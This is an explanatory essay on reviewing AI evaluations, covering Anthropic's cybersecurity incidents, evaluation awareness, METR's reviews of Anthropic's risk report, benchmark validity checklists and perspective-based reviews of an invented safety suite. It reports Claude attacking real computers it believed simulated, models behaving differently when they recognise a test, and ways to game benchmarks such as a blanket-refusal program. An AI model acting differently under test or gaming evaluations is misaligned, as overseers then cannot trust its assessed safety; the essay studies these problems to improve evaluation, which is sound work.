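Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents show how hard it is to interpret an anecdote. In all four, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Attacking a computer that the model believes is simulated is different from knowingly attacking a stranger's. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked the letter back. The transcripts show what Claude did, but finding out whether it would have stopped had it known the truth requires running the scenario again and changing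 what the model is told.

Suppose testers did this, told the model that its target was a real, unrelated company, and saw it attack just as often. That would count against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought no real people were involved, although the model might not have believed the testers. The result wouldn't show that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

Researchers can demand controls where none are needed. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, and may be enough to justify precautions. Showing how often the model does it takes many runs, and showing why also takes controls. A striking transcript is good evidence that a behavior can happen, but researchers go wrong when they use it to make claims about what the model wants.

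### Behaviour that changes under test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test, and sometimes the only signs are in its internal activity. Either way, good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in automated audits that put its models through a range of scenarios. An AI investigator with tools for examining a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model appears to have treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. In November 2026, 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's documentation in *Anthropic should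 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse after recognizing a test, or by how much. The 43% measures only how often recognition seems to have influenced a choice. A model would look safer than it is if it noticed the test and became more careful, but it might look more dangerous than it is if it decided that nothing was at stake.

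If the model recognized tests at random in 43% of cases, and never misbehaved when it did, all the misbehaviour that auditors observe would come from the other 57%. The true rate would then be 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the observed one, which is a tolerable error for most purposes. But recognition is unlikely to be random. If the model recognizes precisely the scenarios that offer the best chance to do serious harm, the audit may provide almost no evidence about how it would behave in them outside a test, and no correction based on the overall 43% will help.

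Comparisons between models have the same problem. If a new model misbehaves less often in an audit than its predecessor did, but also recognizes more of the tests, either better training or better recognition could explain the improvement. To separate the two, researchers need runs that differ only in whether the model believes it is in a test, and that belief is hard to change without changing anything else.

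METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already warned in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to point out that it may be in a test, but asks it to behave as though the consequences could be real. It is difficult to tell from the tests whether Claude behaves this way.

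### The tested system and the one people use

In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on voters' questions. NPR reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

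Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the testing through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found the results comparable.

The objection is fair against a claim about people who use Claude's website, but weaker against a claim about products that other companies build on the API, since those may lack the same safeguards. Even for the website, Anthropic said only that safeguards *may* have been inactive, so it is unclear whether they would have corrected a wrong registration deadline. IFPG's comparison is the right kind of evidence, but how well it answers the objection depends on how many questions it covered and how close the results were. Either side could settle the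 matter by asking the website and the API the same questions on the same day and having people grade the answers without knowing their source.

Testers have known about this mismatch for years. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a workshop where election officials and AI researchers questioned five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the responses inaccurate. AP noted that using an API wasn't exactly how people use chatbots. But testers have good reasons to use APIs, because they can send every model the same question at once and others can repeat the test more easily.

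Testers sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. In the cybersecurity tests that led to the four incidents, Claude ran without the released models' protections, which is standard practice. Such a test can support a claim about what might happen if the protections fail, but not an estimate of how often the released product will do harm.

### METR's review of a safety claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

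Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It thinks each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence can fail separately. But if Anthropic's confidence in earlier models came partly from similar tests, a model's ability to recognize tests could undermine both that evidence and the alignment assessment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

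Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but they gave a different reason, crediting the models' limited capabilities more than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This is a serious criticism because a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have led to that finding even when the risk was higher.

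A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities also needs to be reassessed whenever the models improve. By November, Anthropic had already published its assessment of Mythos 5.2.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the reported evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not check that evidence against the underlying records. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have found every gap in the reasoning and still rated the monitoring too highly.

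Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the reviewers made minor changes after the company's feedback but didn't alter their conclusions.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the earlier terms and didn't have it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much greater access, including extensive non-public data. It covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research too fast for people to manage the risks. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The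 two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement.

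## How do checklists and validity arguments guide a review?

METR's reviewers started from Anthropic's claim and judged whether the reported evidence supported it. A *validity argument* works in much the same way. A checklist review uses the same questions regardless of what anyone has concluded from the scores. Both methods come from the same theory of test validity, but they leave different work to the reviewer.

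### A checklist review, step by step

The survey of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues was a checklist review on a large scale. It went like this:

1. They wrote a codebook, a set of questions about each benchmark's phenomenon, task, metric and claims. The questions came from earlier work on the various kinds of validity. To judge ecological validity, for example, reviewers considered "would a person really use a model in this way?" and chose from a list of answers.
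2. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences and found 2,189 papers that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522, and human reviewers cut them to 445. In a hand-checked sample of 50, the model had wrongly thrown out one of the nine papers that belonged in the review.
3. They matched papers to 29 reviewers by area of expertise. One primary reviewer read each paper and filled in the codebook.
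4. A second person translated the answers into a shorter list of options that could be counted, and the primary reviewer checked the translation.
5. For 46 randomly chosen papers, another reviewer filled in the codebook independently, so that the team could measure agreement.
6. The first author read through all the answers and drafted recommendations, which the group revised over five meetings. These became a checklist for people who build or assess benchmarks.

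The reviewers reviewed the 445 papers using the codebook, and the checklist was based on what they found. Nobody has applied the checklist itself to those papers.

### How often two reviewers agree

Two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer, and they will do so more often when a question has two options than when it has five. The Brennan–Prediger kappa corrects for this. If *P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of papers on which the reviewers agree and *k* is the number of options, then

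kappa = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

A kappa of 0 is what guessers would get if they picked every option equally often, and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the results:

| Question in the codebook | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Could this task plausibly measure the phenomenon? | 95% | .93 |
| Do the claims stay within the definition? | 93% | .85 |
| Is there a human baseline? | 80% | .61 |
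| Do the authors assess their benchmark's validity? | 54% | .31 |
| Is the task ecologically valid? | 32% | .15 |
| How did the authors sample the items? | 38% | .12 |
| Do the authors define the phenomenon? | 54% | .07 |

Two of these questions have the same raw agreement, 54%, but different kappas. The definitions question is yes-or-no, so guessers would agree half the time. The validity question has three options, so 54% is further above chance.

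The mean kappa over 30 questions was .524, which can be used to estimate how often a single reviewer is wrong. Suppose a yes-or-no question with this kappa has a right answer, and each of two reviewers independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. The reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *P*<sub>o</sub> = (1 − *e*)<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>2</sup>, and the kappa is (1 − 2*e*)<sup>2</sup>. Setting this to .524 gives an *e* of about 0.14, so a single reviewer would be wrong on about four of 30 such questions. The true figure could be higher, because reviewers with the same training may make the same mistake, and the kappa counts that as agreement.

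Agreement also varied widely around that average. Reviewers agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its phenomenon, little better than two people tossing coins. That result comes from only about 40 papers, so the 54% could be off by 15 points either way. Even so, the reviewers' judgments are a shaky basis for saying that 78.2% of papers offer a definition, and a shakier one for telling a particular team that theirs doesn't.

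The high kappas also need careful interpretation. Across the survey, reviewers answered "yes" 435 times and "no" 18 times when asked whether a paper's claims stayed within its definition. Two people who said "yes" at random to 96% of papers would agree about 92% of the time, and the reviewers agreed 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the better-known coefficient, adjusts for lopsided answers like these. Bean and colleagues avoided it because it can drop close to zero when nearly all the answers are the same, even if the reviewers are competent. Their reason is fair, but without that adjustment, a kappa of .85 on this question is little evidence that reviewers can recognize an overblown claim, since they hardly ever reported one.

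### GSM8K against the checklist

The checklist has eight parts and 28 items. Bean and colleagues demonstrate it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Some of their findings concern *contamination*, in which test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. One precaution is a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test and leave it out of the training data.

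| Part of the checklist | What it brings out about GSM8K | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The definition is clear, but the problems call on both reading comprehension and logical reasoning | How much each skill contributes to a score |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Calculation can lower scores, and the calculator is not built into the benchmark | Whether calculation is part of the construct |
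| Build a representative dataset | The writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the results; there are no reworded versions | What range of problems would be representative |
| Acknowledge reused data | The problems are new | Little |
| Prepare for contamination | It needs a canary string and a held-out set; models do worse on similar new problems | How much of that drop is due to memorization |
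| Use statistics | The sample is large, and results include standard deviations over several runs | How large a difference matters |
| Analyze errors | The original paper has no error analysis | Which errors are failures of reasoning |
| Justify validity | The paper compares GSM8K with earlier math datasets, but doesn't connect math problems to logical reasoning in general | Whether that connection holds |

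Several of these findings are useful and easy to act on. For the calculation problem, Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 4 × 24 / 16, and having the scoring software calculate the result. Every model would then get the same help with arithmetic, whoever ran the test.

The demonstration also misses faults that other people found in GSM8K. The checklist includes an item on verifying the quality of every question, and according to the assessment, human annotators tested the dataset before release. But Vendrow and colleagues found faulty items by looking at the problems that models got wrong. The answer format is simple, as Bean and colleagues say, but HELM's scorer still rejected the answer "$7.00". That bug is in HELM, so reviewers could hardly have caught it from GSM8K's own paper, though they should have caught it when reviewing a published HELM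 score.

No checklist item directly addresses correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The error analysis section covers failures, but these cases are counted as successes. A thoughtful reviewer might still raise the problem under the item on justifying the metric, but would have to think of it first.

Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every checklist item. They recommend that developers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain why they skipped any items. Later reviewers can then dispute those answers and explanations.

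### Scoring benchmarks with BetterBench

A checklist can also produce a grade. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) draws 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers, and applies them to 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K and the bias test BBQ. Eight of the benchmarks test game-playing agents and other systems that are not general-purpose models. Fourteen of the criteria concern a benchmark's design. The rest cover its code, documentation and upkeep, including whether the code has comments and whether there is a person to contact.

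A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for acknowledging the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. On the criterion about defining the tested ability, a benchmark gets 10 points for naming the ability and 15 for also defining it, even if the definition is poor. It gets another 15 for describing how the ability translates into each task, even if the description is unconvincing. BBQ could get full marks on both criteria, despite the doubts about what its accuracy score measures.

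*BetterBench* says in its limitations section that construct validity is beyond the scope of the assessment, because judging it would probably take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. It scores criteria that developers control and outsiders can check fairly easily. The team discussed *gameability*, the ease with which a model can raise its score without improving at the tested ability, but didn't score it. Limiting the criteria in this way makes the scoring more consistent but leaves out flaws like the one that rewards idle agents on τ-bench. The criterion on random performance comes closest to covering that flaw, since a developer who tried out a trivial agent to satisfy it might well have noticed the problem.

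*BetterBench* had at least two of its authors score each benchmark independently and then agree on a final score. A third was available to break ties but was never needed. The method and results sections give no coefficient for how much the scorers initially agreed, so there is no figure to compare with the .524 from Bean and colleagues. Their larger survey measures how much reviewers disagree, but about 400 of its papers had only one reviewer. Individual scores in *BetterBench* are probably more dependable because at least two people had to agree on each one, but readers can't tell which scores were disputed.

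MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, scored lowest, with a weighted average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. The team considers a score of 10 reasonably good, so a developer could fairly cite GPQA as one of the better benchmarks, but its rating doesn't establish what a high score on GPQA shows about a model.

### Starting from the claim

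A reviewer needs to know what someone wants to conclude from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the testing theorist Michael Kane's account of validity to AI benchmarks. The reviewer first sets out the *interpretation or use argument*, the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion or decision. In the *validity argument*, the reviewer then assesses whether there is enough evidence for that chain. If an inference is weak, the reviewer can narrow the claim and assess it again.

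More general claims need more evidence, partly because they usually depend on more inferences. If a conclusion depends on five inferences and a reviewer is 90% confident in each, the reviewer should be only about 59% confident that all five hold, assuming the doubts are independent. Direct evidence for the conclusion could raise that figure, but claims about general abilities seldom have any.

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to work out which evidence a claim needs. The reviewer decides whether the claim is about a construct, such as reasoning, or about something directly measurable, which they call a *criterion*, and then compares it with what the test measured. If the claim is about the same thing the test measured, the reviewer mainly checks whether the questions cover the subject and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about a different criterion, the reviewer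 also needs evidence that the test result predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence, including evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

This differs from the influential view of testing theorist Samuel Messick, who treated all these kinds of evidence as parts of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues separate them so that reviewers don't demand a theory of reasoning when a simple prediction would be enough. People can use a reliable predictor without knowing what it measures, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of sweaty palms.

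### From exam questions to general reasoning

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry meant to be hard to answer even with Google. Model developers have presented scores on it as a sign of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues use it as their main example, relying only on the evidence in the GPQA paper. They divide the argument from GPQA scores to "this model can reason in general" into roughly five inferences.

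One step in the validity argument is generalizing from these questions to others like them. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialized knowledge. But the choice of writers may have left some subfields with few questions. A systematic map of topics would show whether it did.

Academic exams often use multiple choice, so the format is somewhat realistic. But nobody had tested whether the results carry over to other formats and settings, either by comparing them with scores on other science tests or by varying the question format.

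Inferring from a model's GPQA score that it can answer scientific questions generally takes more evidence than a comparison with human experts. The missing evidence is a correlation with scores on real graduate exams, or a study of whether models with higher GPQA scores do better scientific work.

**From answering scientific questions to scientific reasoning.** The claim is now about a construct. A model could do well by reasoning or by recalling facts, and the score alone doesn't show which. The GPQA paper compared the results with those of people who could search the web, which partly separates reasoning from knowledge. But these people had limited time, which may have lowered their scores regardless of how well they reasoned. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend comparing GPQA with other reasoning tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the separate abilities behind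 a set of scores.

**Extending a claim from scientific reasoning to reasoning in general** requires a *nomological network*, Cronbach and Meehl's term for a map of how constructs relate to one another and to things people can observe. Psychologists have proposed such maps for human intelligence, linking arithmetic tests to working memory, for instance. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research has no explicit equivalent. A reviewer therefore can't say how much a model's success in chemistry should raise confidence in its legal or medical reasoning.

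The evidence supports the narrow claim, that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, fairly well. The broad claim lacks evidence from about the third inference onward. Nothing is wrong with GPQA itself, so a reviewer who reported "GPQA is invalid" would be raising a false alarm.

How much the gaps matter depends on how people intend to use the result. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that stakeholders decide in advance how much risk they will accept and demand stronger evidence when the risk is higher, for example for medical triage than for puzzle games. They also count the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. If an employer replaced skilled staff with a model because of its GPQA score, and the model turned out to be good only at structured exam questions, that would count against this use of the test.

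### Do the recommendations agree?

Teams that want to follow good practice have many recommendations to choose from. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 papers and reports with advice on evaluating AI and extracted 730 items. Two people sorted each item by type, purpose and stage of the evaluation, and they agreed closely, with Cohen's kappas between .865 and .895 for the categories that allowed one label. This agreement shows that two people could consistently recognize, for example, advice about reporting, but not that the 52 sources give the same advice.

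The review offers less on that question by design, since the team recorded conflicting recommendations without trying to resolve or count them. It did compare seven frameworks, including *BetterBench* and the checklist of Bean and colleagues, on 11 topics. Only two of the topics, initial design and development, are clearly covered by all seven. The checklist clearly covers the definition of the construct but only partly covers upkeep after release, and the reverse is true of *BetterBench*. Even where two frameworks cover the same topic, they may recommend different things. The team has begun a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, to find out where they agree.

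The 730 items do show what advisers pay attention to. Reporting and transparency come up in 44% of them, and reliability and validity in 21%. An item could have several labels, so the groups overlap.

*Evaluation Cards* is also a tool that automatically gathers published information about benchmarks, partly because its developers think that few people fill in long forms. It covers 635 benchmarks, and for the median one it found only 10.7% of the information it looks for. Only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies much of this information, so a benchmark with a thorough paper could still look poorly documented. Missing settings are a clearer problem, as more than nine in ten results came without the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are.

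### Reporting without validity, and arguments without a list

The main objection to checklists is that they can reward reporting whether or not the evaluation is valid. In *BetterBench*, benchmarks with higher design scores also tended to score higher on code, documentation and maintenance, with a correlation of .69. This may be because careful developers do everything well, or because some developers write more down, which earns many of the points in both scores.

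Developers' disclosures are also a poor guide to what is wrong with an evaluation. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite an examination of 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering. Every paper had at least one pitfall specific to language models, but the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls. The percentage may not apply to evaluation suites, since the examination covered research papers in general. Still, a reviewer who ticks "limitations are documented" knows only that the developers disclosed at least one limitation.

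*BetterBench* acknowledges that developers could game its scores by choosing the easy criteria, but replies that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is true, but I think a better defence is that reporting makes other kinds of review possible, because nobody can check whether the tasks fit a construct that the developers never defined.

A validity argument can't be satisfied by paperwork alone, but it depends heavily on who writes it. A reviewer who doesn't know that scorers can reject a correct answer such as "$7.00" may never write down the inference that a correct answer earns a point. Salaudeen and colleagues rate the evidence for their GPQA claims on a three-level scale and call the ratings subjective, but they don't report how often two reviewers would give the same ratings. They defend their approach by arguing that validation is a continuing process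 that no checklist can complete. Because each inference is written out, a second reviewer can challenge a weak one without redoing the rest. They also supply tables of common risks and ways to investigate them, which work somewhat like a checklist.

Checklists also require skill. Some of the lowest kappas in the codebook were for ecological validity and sampling, where reviewers had to make the same sort of judgement as in a validity argument. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist of Zhu and colleagues combines a checklist with a validity argument, since its conditions for task and outcome validity are inferences that any claim about an agent's ability relies on.

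None of these projects tested how many known flaws reviewers find with its method, or how many false alarms they raise. Bean and colleagues measured agreement between people who used the same codebook, which Campbell and Fiske would have called reliability. The *BetterBench* team asked stakeholders for feedback and checked its framework against its own criteria. Salaudeen and colleagues worked through case studies and left empirical testing for later. Zhu and colleagues come closest, because their checklist accompanied the discovery of serious, demonstrable flaws in widely used benchmarks. But experts who can write such a checklist might have found the same flaws without it, and no second group of similar experts reviewed the same benchmarks unaided.

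## How does a review with assigned viewpoints work?

In an assigned-viewpoint review, the organizer divides responsibility for the evaluation among the reviewers and gives each one written instructions. Checklists and validity arguments leave each reviewer responsible for the whole evaluation. Software engineers developed the method to find mistakes in designs and requirements before anyone wrote the program, so the procedures need some adapting to work on an evaluation suite.

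### Active design reviews

In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985) describe how the US Naval Research Laboratory reviewed the design of new flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. Parnas and Weiss were unhappy with the usual review, in which people received a huge pile of documents a few weeks ahead, read what they could, sat through a presentation and then joined a discussion. Because everyone was responsible for everything, it was possible that no one had examined any part closely. Reviewers who hadn't understood the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

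Parnas and Weiss replaced the big meeting with several small reviews, each with one purpose and reviewers suited to it. For the part of the design covering the aircraft's devices, experts on those devices judged whether the design's assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced a device with another model. Programmers who had worked with such devices checked whether other programs could use them efficiently. Aviation programmers without that experience checked whether the assumptions and the functions were consistent. Parnas and Weiss thought that knowing little about the devices might help with this last check, presumably because such a reader can't fill gaps from memory.

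Parnas and Weiss also changed the questions. Reviewers who are asked whether any assumption justifies a function can say yes without having read the document. Parnas and Weiss asked *which* assumptions show that the function can work as described, so reviewers had to find them. The same change would improve many questions about AI evaluations. For example, "Does the score support the claim?" could become "What result would count against the claim, and where did the makers look for it?"

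This works only if the documents contain something to compare, so the designers listed their assumptions separately, even those a careful reader could have inferred. For example, one function reported whether the system was in a given mode, and the list included the assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. If that assumption had been missing, a reviewer should have asked what the function reports halfway through a change. In an AI evaluation, a written chain of inferences from score to claim could serve the same purpose.

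Finally, Parnas and Weiss asked a few people to review the design as a whole, in case the organizers had missed an important question. They report finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts.

### From types of defect to types of reader

In 1995 Porter, Votta and Basili tested a related method, *defect-based reading*, in which each reviewer looks for one class of defect. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with professional developers and printed the full instructions in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The reviewers read requirements documents for two control systems, a car's cruise control and a water level monitor.

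Porter and Votta started from a list of defect types and expanded it into a checklist. They then replaced some of the checklist's questions with *reading scenarios*, written procedures for answering them. One scenario dealt with inconsistent data types, another with incorrect functions, and another with missing or ambiguous functions. For instance, the checklist asks whether the document specifies all changes of mode deterministically, which a reviewer could tick without thinking about any specific event. A reviewer using the scenario instead lists the events that the system monitors in each mode, then looks for a sequence of events that would allow the system to switch to more than one new mode.

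The scenarios were more detailed than the checklist but covered fewer faults. Porter and Votta applied the scenarios themselves after the experiment and estimated that the three together addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) had each reviewer read software requirements as a tester, a designer or a user, all of whom would need the document. Working from the requirements, the tester wrote tests, the designer drew up a high-level design, and the user wrote a manual. Reviewers are more likely to notice a gap in a document when it stops them from finishing their work.

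The tester makes up at least one test for every requirement and considers five questions along the way:

1. Do I have all the information I need to identify what I'm testing and write a reasonable test?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Can I be sure that the test will give the right value in the right units?
4. Could a programmer interpret this requirement differently, and would that change my test?
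5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what I know about this kind of system?

One of the documents was for a cash machine. In a sample requirement, the bank's computer checks whether a card's bank code is valid, meaning that the bank issued the card. Trying to write a test for this requirement reveals problems that someone who only reads it would miss. The tester has trouble with the first question because the listed inputs are a serial number and a password, with no bank code. Perhaps the serial number contains the code, but the requirement doesn't mention this. The fourth question leads the tester to consider a card that the bank issued and later cancelled. One programmer might accept the card because the bank did issue it, and another might reject it. If a different requirement has the machine reject cancelled cards, the tester may also have found a contradiction.

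Later scenarios have a standard form, which Laitenberger, Atkinson and El Emam (2000) used for reviewing software design diagrams in *Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects*. An introduction explains what this reader cares about, instructions describe what to extract or build, and questions help the reader judge the result. The organizer can also use what the reviewer builds to check whether they followed the instructions, which is useful because reviewers sometimes don't. Basili and colleagues noticed that experienced reviewers were more likely to fall back on old habits, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do."

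In *Generalizing Perspective-based Inspection to handle Object-Oriented Development Artifacts*, Laitenberger and Atkinson object that a reviewer who writes a whole design repeats the designer's work. They recommend that reviewers build only what nobody else was going to build. This is less of a problem for AI evaluations if reviewers build things the suite's makers hadn't planned to make, such as a program that cheats on the test.

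Two of their other suggestions also suit reviews of AI evaluations. They define a flaw as anything that stops a product from meeting its quality requirements, which is broad enough to include construct validity flaws. They also recommend organizing a review around what the documents describe, because information about it is often scattered across them. For example, the scoring rule of an AI evaluation may appear in the paper, the code and the instructions to an AI judge. A reviewer who gets only the paper can't notice that the code applies a different rule.

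Kitchenham, Zhu, Babar and colleagues used viewpoints such as researcher and practitioner to review guidelines for reporting experiments. This may be the closest precedent for reviewing an evaluation this way, because the guidelines are about research methods, though they contain no test items or scores. AI reviewers can also be assigned viewpoints, as in *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026).

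### When should specialists find more?

According to Laitenberger and colleagues, the method assumes that a reader with an assigned viewpoint has a high chance of finding some flaws and a lower chance of finding the rest. Whether this helps the team depends on the size of both chances.

Suppose three general reviewers each have a 0.3 chance of finding a given flaw, and that they find or miss it independently. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 0.343, so the team finds it with probability

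1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 0.657.

Now replace them with three specialists, each responsible for a different class of flaw. They have a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw in their own class and a 0.2 chance of finding any other. A flaw in one of the three classes faces one specialist and two outsiders, so the team finds it with probability

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

If focusing on one class makes the specialists less alert to other flaws, the 0.2 may fall to 0.1, and the team then does worse than the general reviewers. It also does worse on flaws in classes that no specialist was assigned.

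| Team of three | Flaw in a covered class | Flaw in no one's class |
|---|---|---|
| General reviewers (0.3 for every flaw) | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| Specialists (0.5 in own class, 0.2 elsewhere) | 0.68 | 0.488 |
| Specialists (0.5 in own class, 0.1 elsewhere) | 0.595 | 0.271 |

Let *q* be a specialist's chance of finding a flaw outside their own class. The two teams are equally likely to miss a flaw in a covered class when 0.5(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> = 0.343, which gives a *q* of about 0.17.

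If the flaws divide evenly among the three classes, each specialist with chances of 0.5 and 0.2 finds 30% of them on average, the same as a general reviewer. The team gains a little because its members find the same flaws less often. Sharper specialization increases the gain. Chances of 0.7 and 0.1 also average 0.3, but the team then finds a covered flaw with probability 0.757.

Flaws that belong to no one's class can easily cancel this advantage. If specialists have a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw in their own class and a 0.2 chance outside it, the general reviewers find more flaws on average once more than about 12% of the flaws belong to no one's class. Porter and Votta's estimate suggests that this share can reach half. The specialists would then find 58% of all flaws on average, against 66% for the general reviewers, and would need a 0.73 chance in their own class to match them. But this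 may be too pessimistic, because Basili and colleagues report that the scenario readers in the 1995 experiment were no worse than others at finding defects outside their class. In that case *q* would stay at 0.3, and the specialists would do at least as well on every kind of flaw.

In practice the classes overlap. In the 1995 run of Basili and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who read the cash machine document as designers found 11 defects between them, and testers or users also found nine of those. The viewpoints were therefore less distinct than the assignments suggest, though overlap is still useful if it catches flaws that the responsible specialist missed.

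The sums also assume that reviewers miss flaws independently, which fails if they have the same blind spots. Suppose each general reviewer has a 0.6 chance of finding half of the flaws and no chance of finding the other half. Each still finds 30% on average, but the team finds only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>) = 0.468,

or 47% of the flaws instead of 66%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can never bring this above 50%. A single specialist with a 0.5 chance of noticing each of the hidden flaws would find half of them, so this is where a new viewpoint could help most.

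An assigned viewpoint helps only if it changes what the reviewer notices. Three machine learning researchers with the same training may overlook the same problem even if one is told to read as a pharmacist. This can happen with AI reviewers too. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that language models reviewing research papers concentrated on technical validity and tended to overlook novelty, while human experts were more balanced. A second model with the same habits would add less than predicted by calculations that assume reviewers are independent.

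### Five viewpoints on an invented safety suite

The following test suite and its flaws are illustrative. Its makers want to measure harmlessness, which they define as not contributing to harm, whether or not the user intends harm. They have written 600 requests for dangerous help, 100 in each of six areas, including overdoses, weapons and fraud. The model receives each request as a single message. A program counts a response as a refusal if the first sentence contains a phrase such as "I can't help". The makers claim that any model refusing at least 95% of the requests is safe to use in a pharmacy chain's online chat.

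In Laitenberger and Atkinson's procedure for writing scenarios, the organizer first finds all the documents that describe the thing under review and lists the people who have an interest in it. The organizer then works out what each of them needs to know, writes instructions for extracting it, and finally writes questions, which reviewers should be able to answer from what they have extracted. For this suite, the organizer chooses five viewpoints and, for each one, plants a flaw for reviewers with that viewpoint to find.

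**The construct specialist** draws up a table with a row for each part of the makers' definition and lists the requests that test it. The specialist then asks which rows are empty and what besides harmlessness could raise the score. The row for unintended harm is empty because every request comes from someone who plainly means to do harm. The suite never tests whether the model answers an innocent question dangerously, for example by giving the wrong dose of a painkiller.

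**The test taker** wants to pass without having the ability. This reviewer writes the simplest program that would score 95% without judging whether a request is dangerous, then looks for items the program would fail. A one-line program that answers "I can't help with that" to every request would be useless to the pharmacy's customers, but it scores 100% because the suite contains no harmless requests. Similarly, an agent that did nothing could score 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench.

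**The scorer** writes 20 sample responses, ranging from plain refusals to full instructions, with some awkward mixtures of the two. The reviewer grades them by hand using the makers' definition, then works out how the scoring program would grade each one. Where the grades differ, the reviewer decides which is right. For example, one sample opens with "I can't help with that, but" and goes on to give the dangerous information, and the program counts it as a refusal. The reviewer grades by hand first because someone who had already studied the program might start to grade the way it does.

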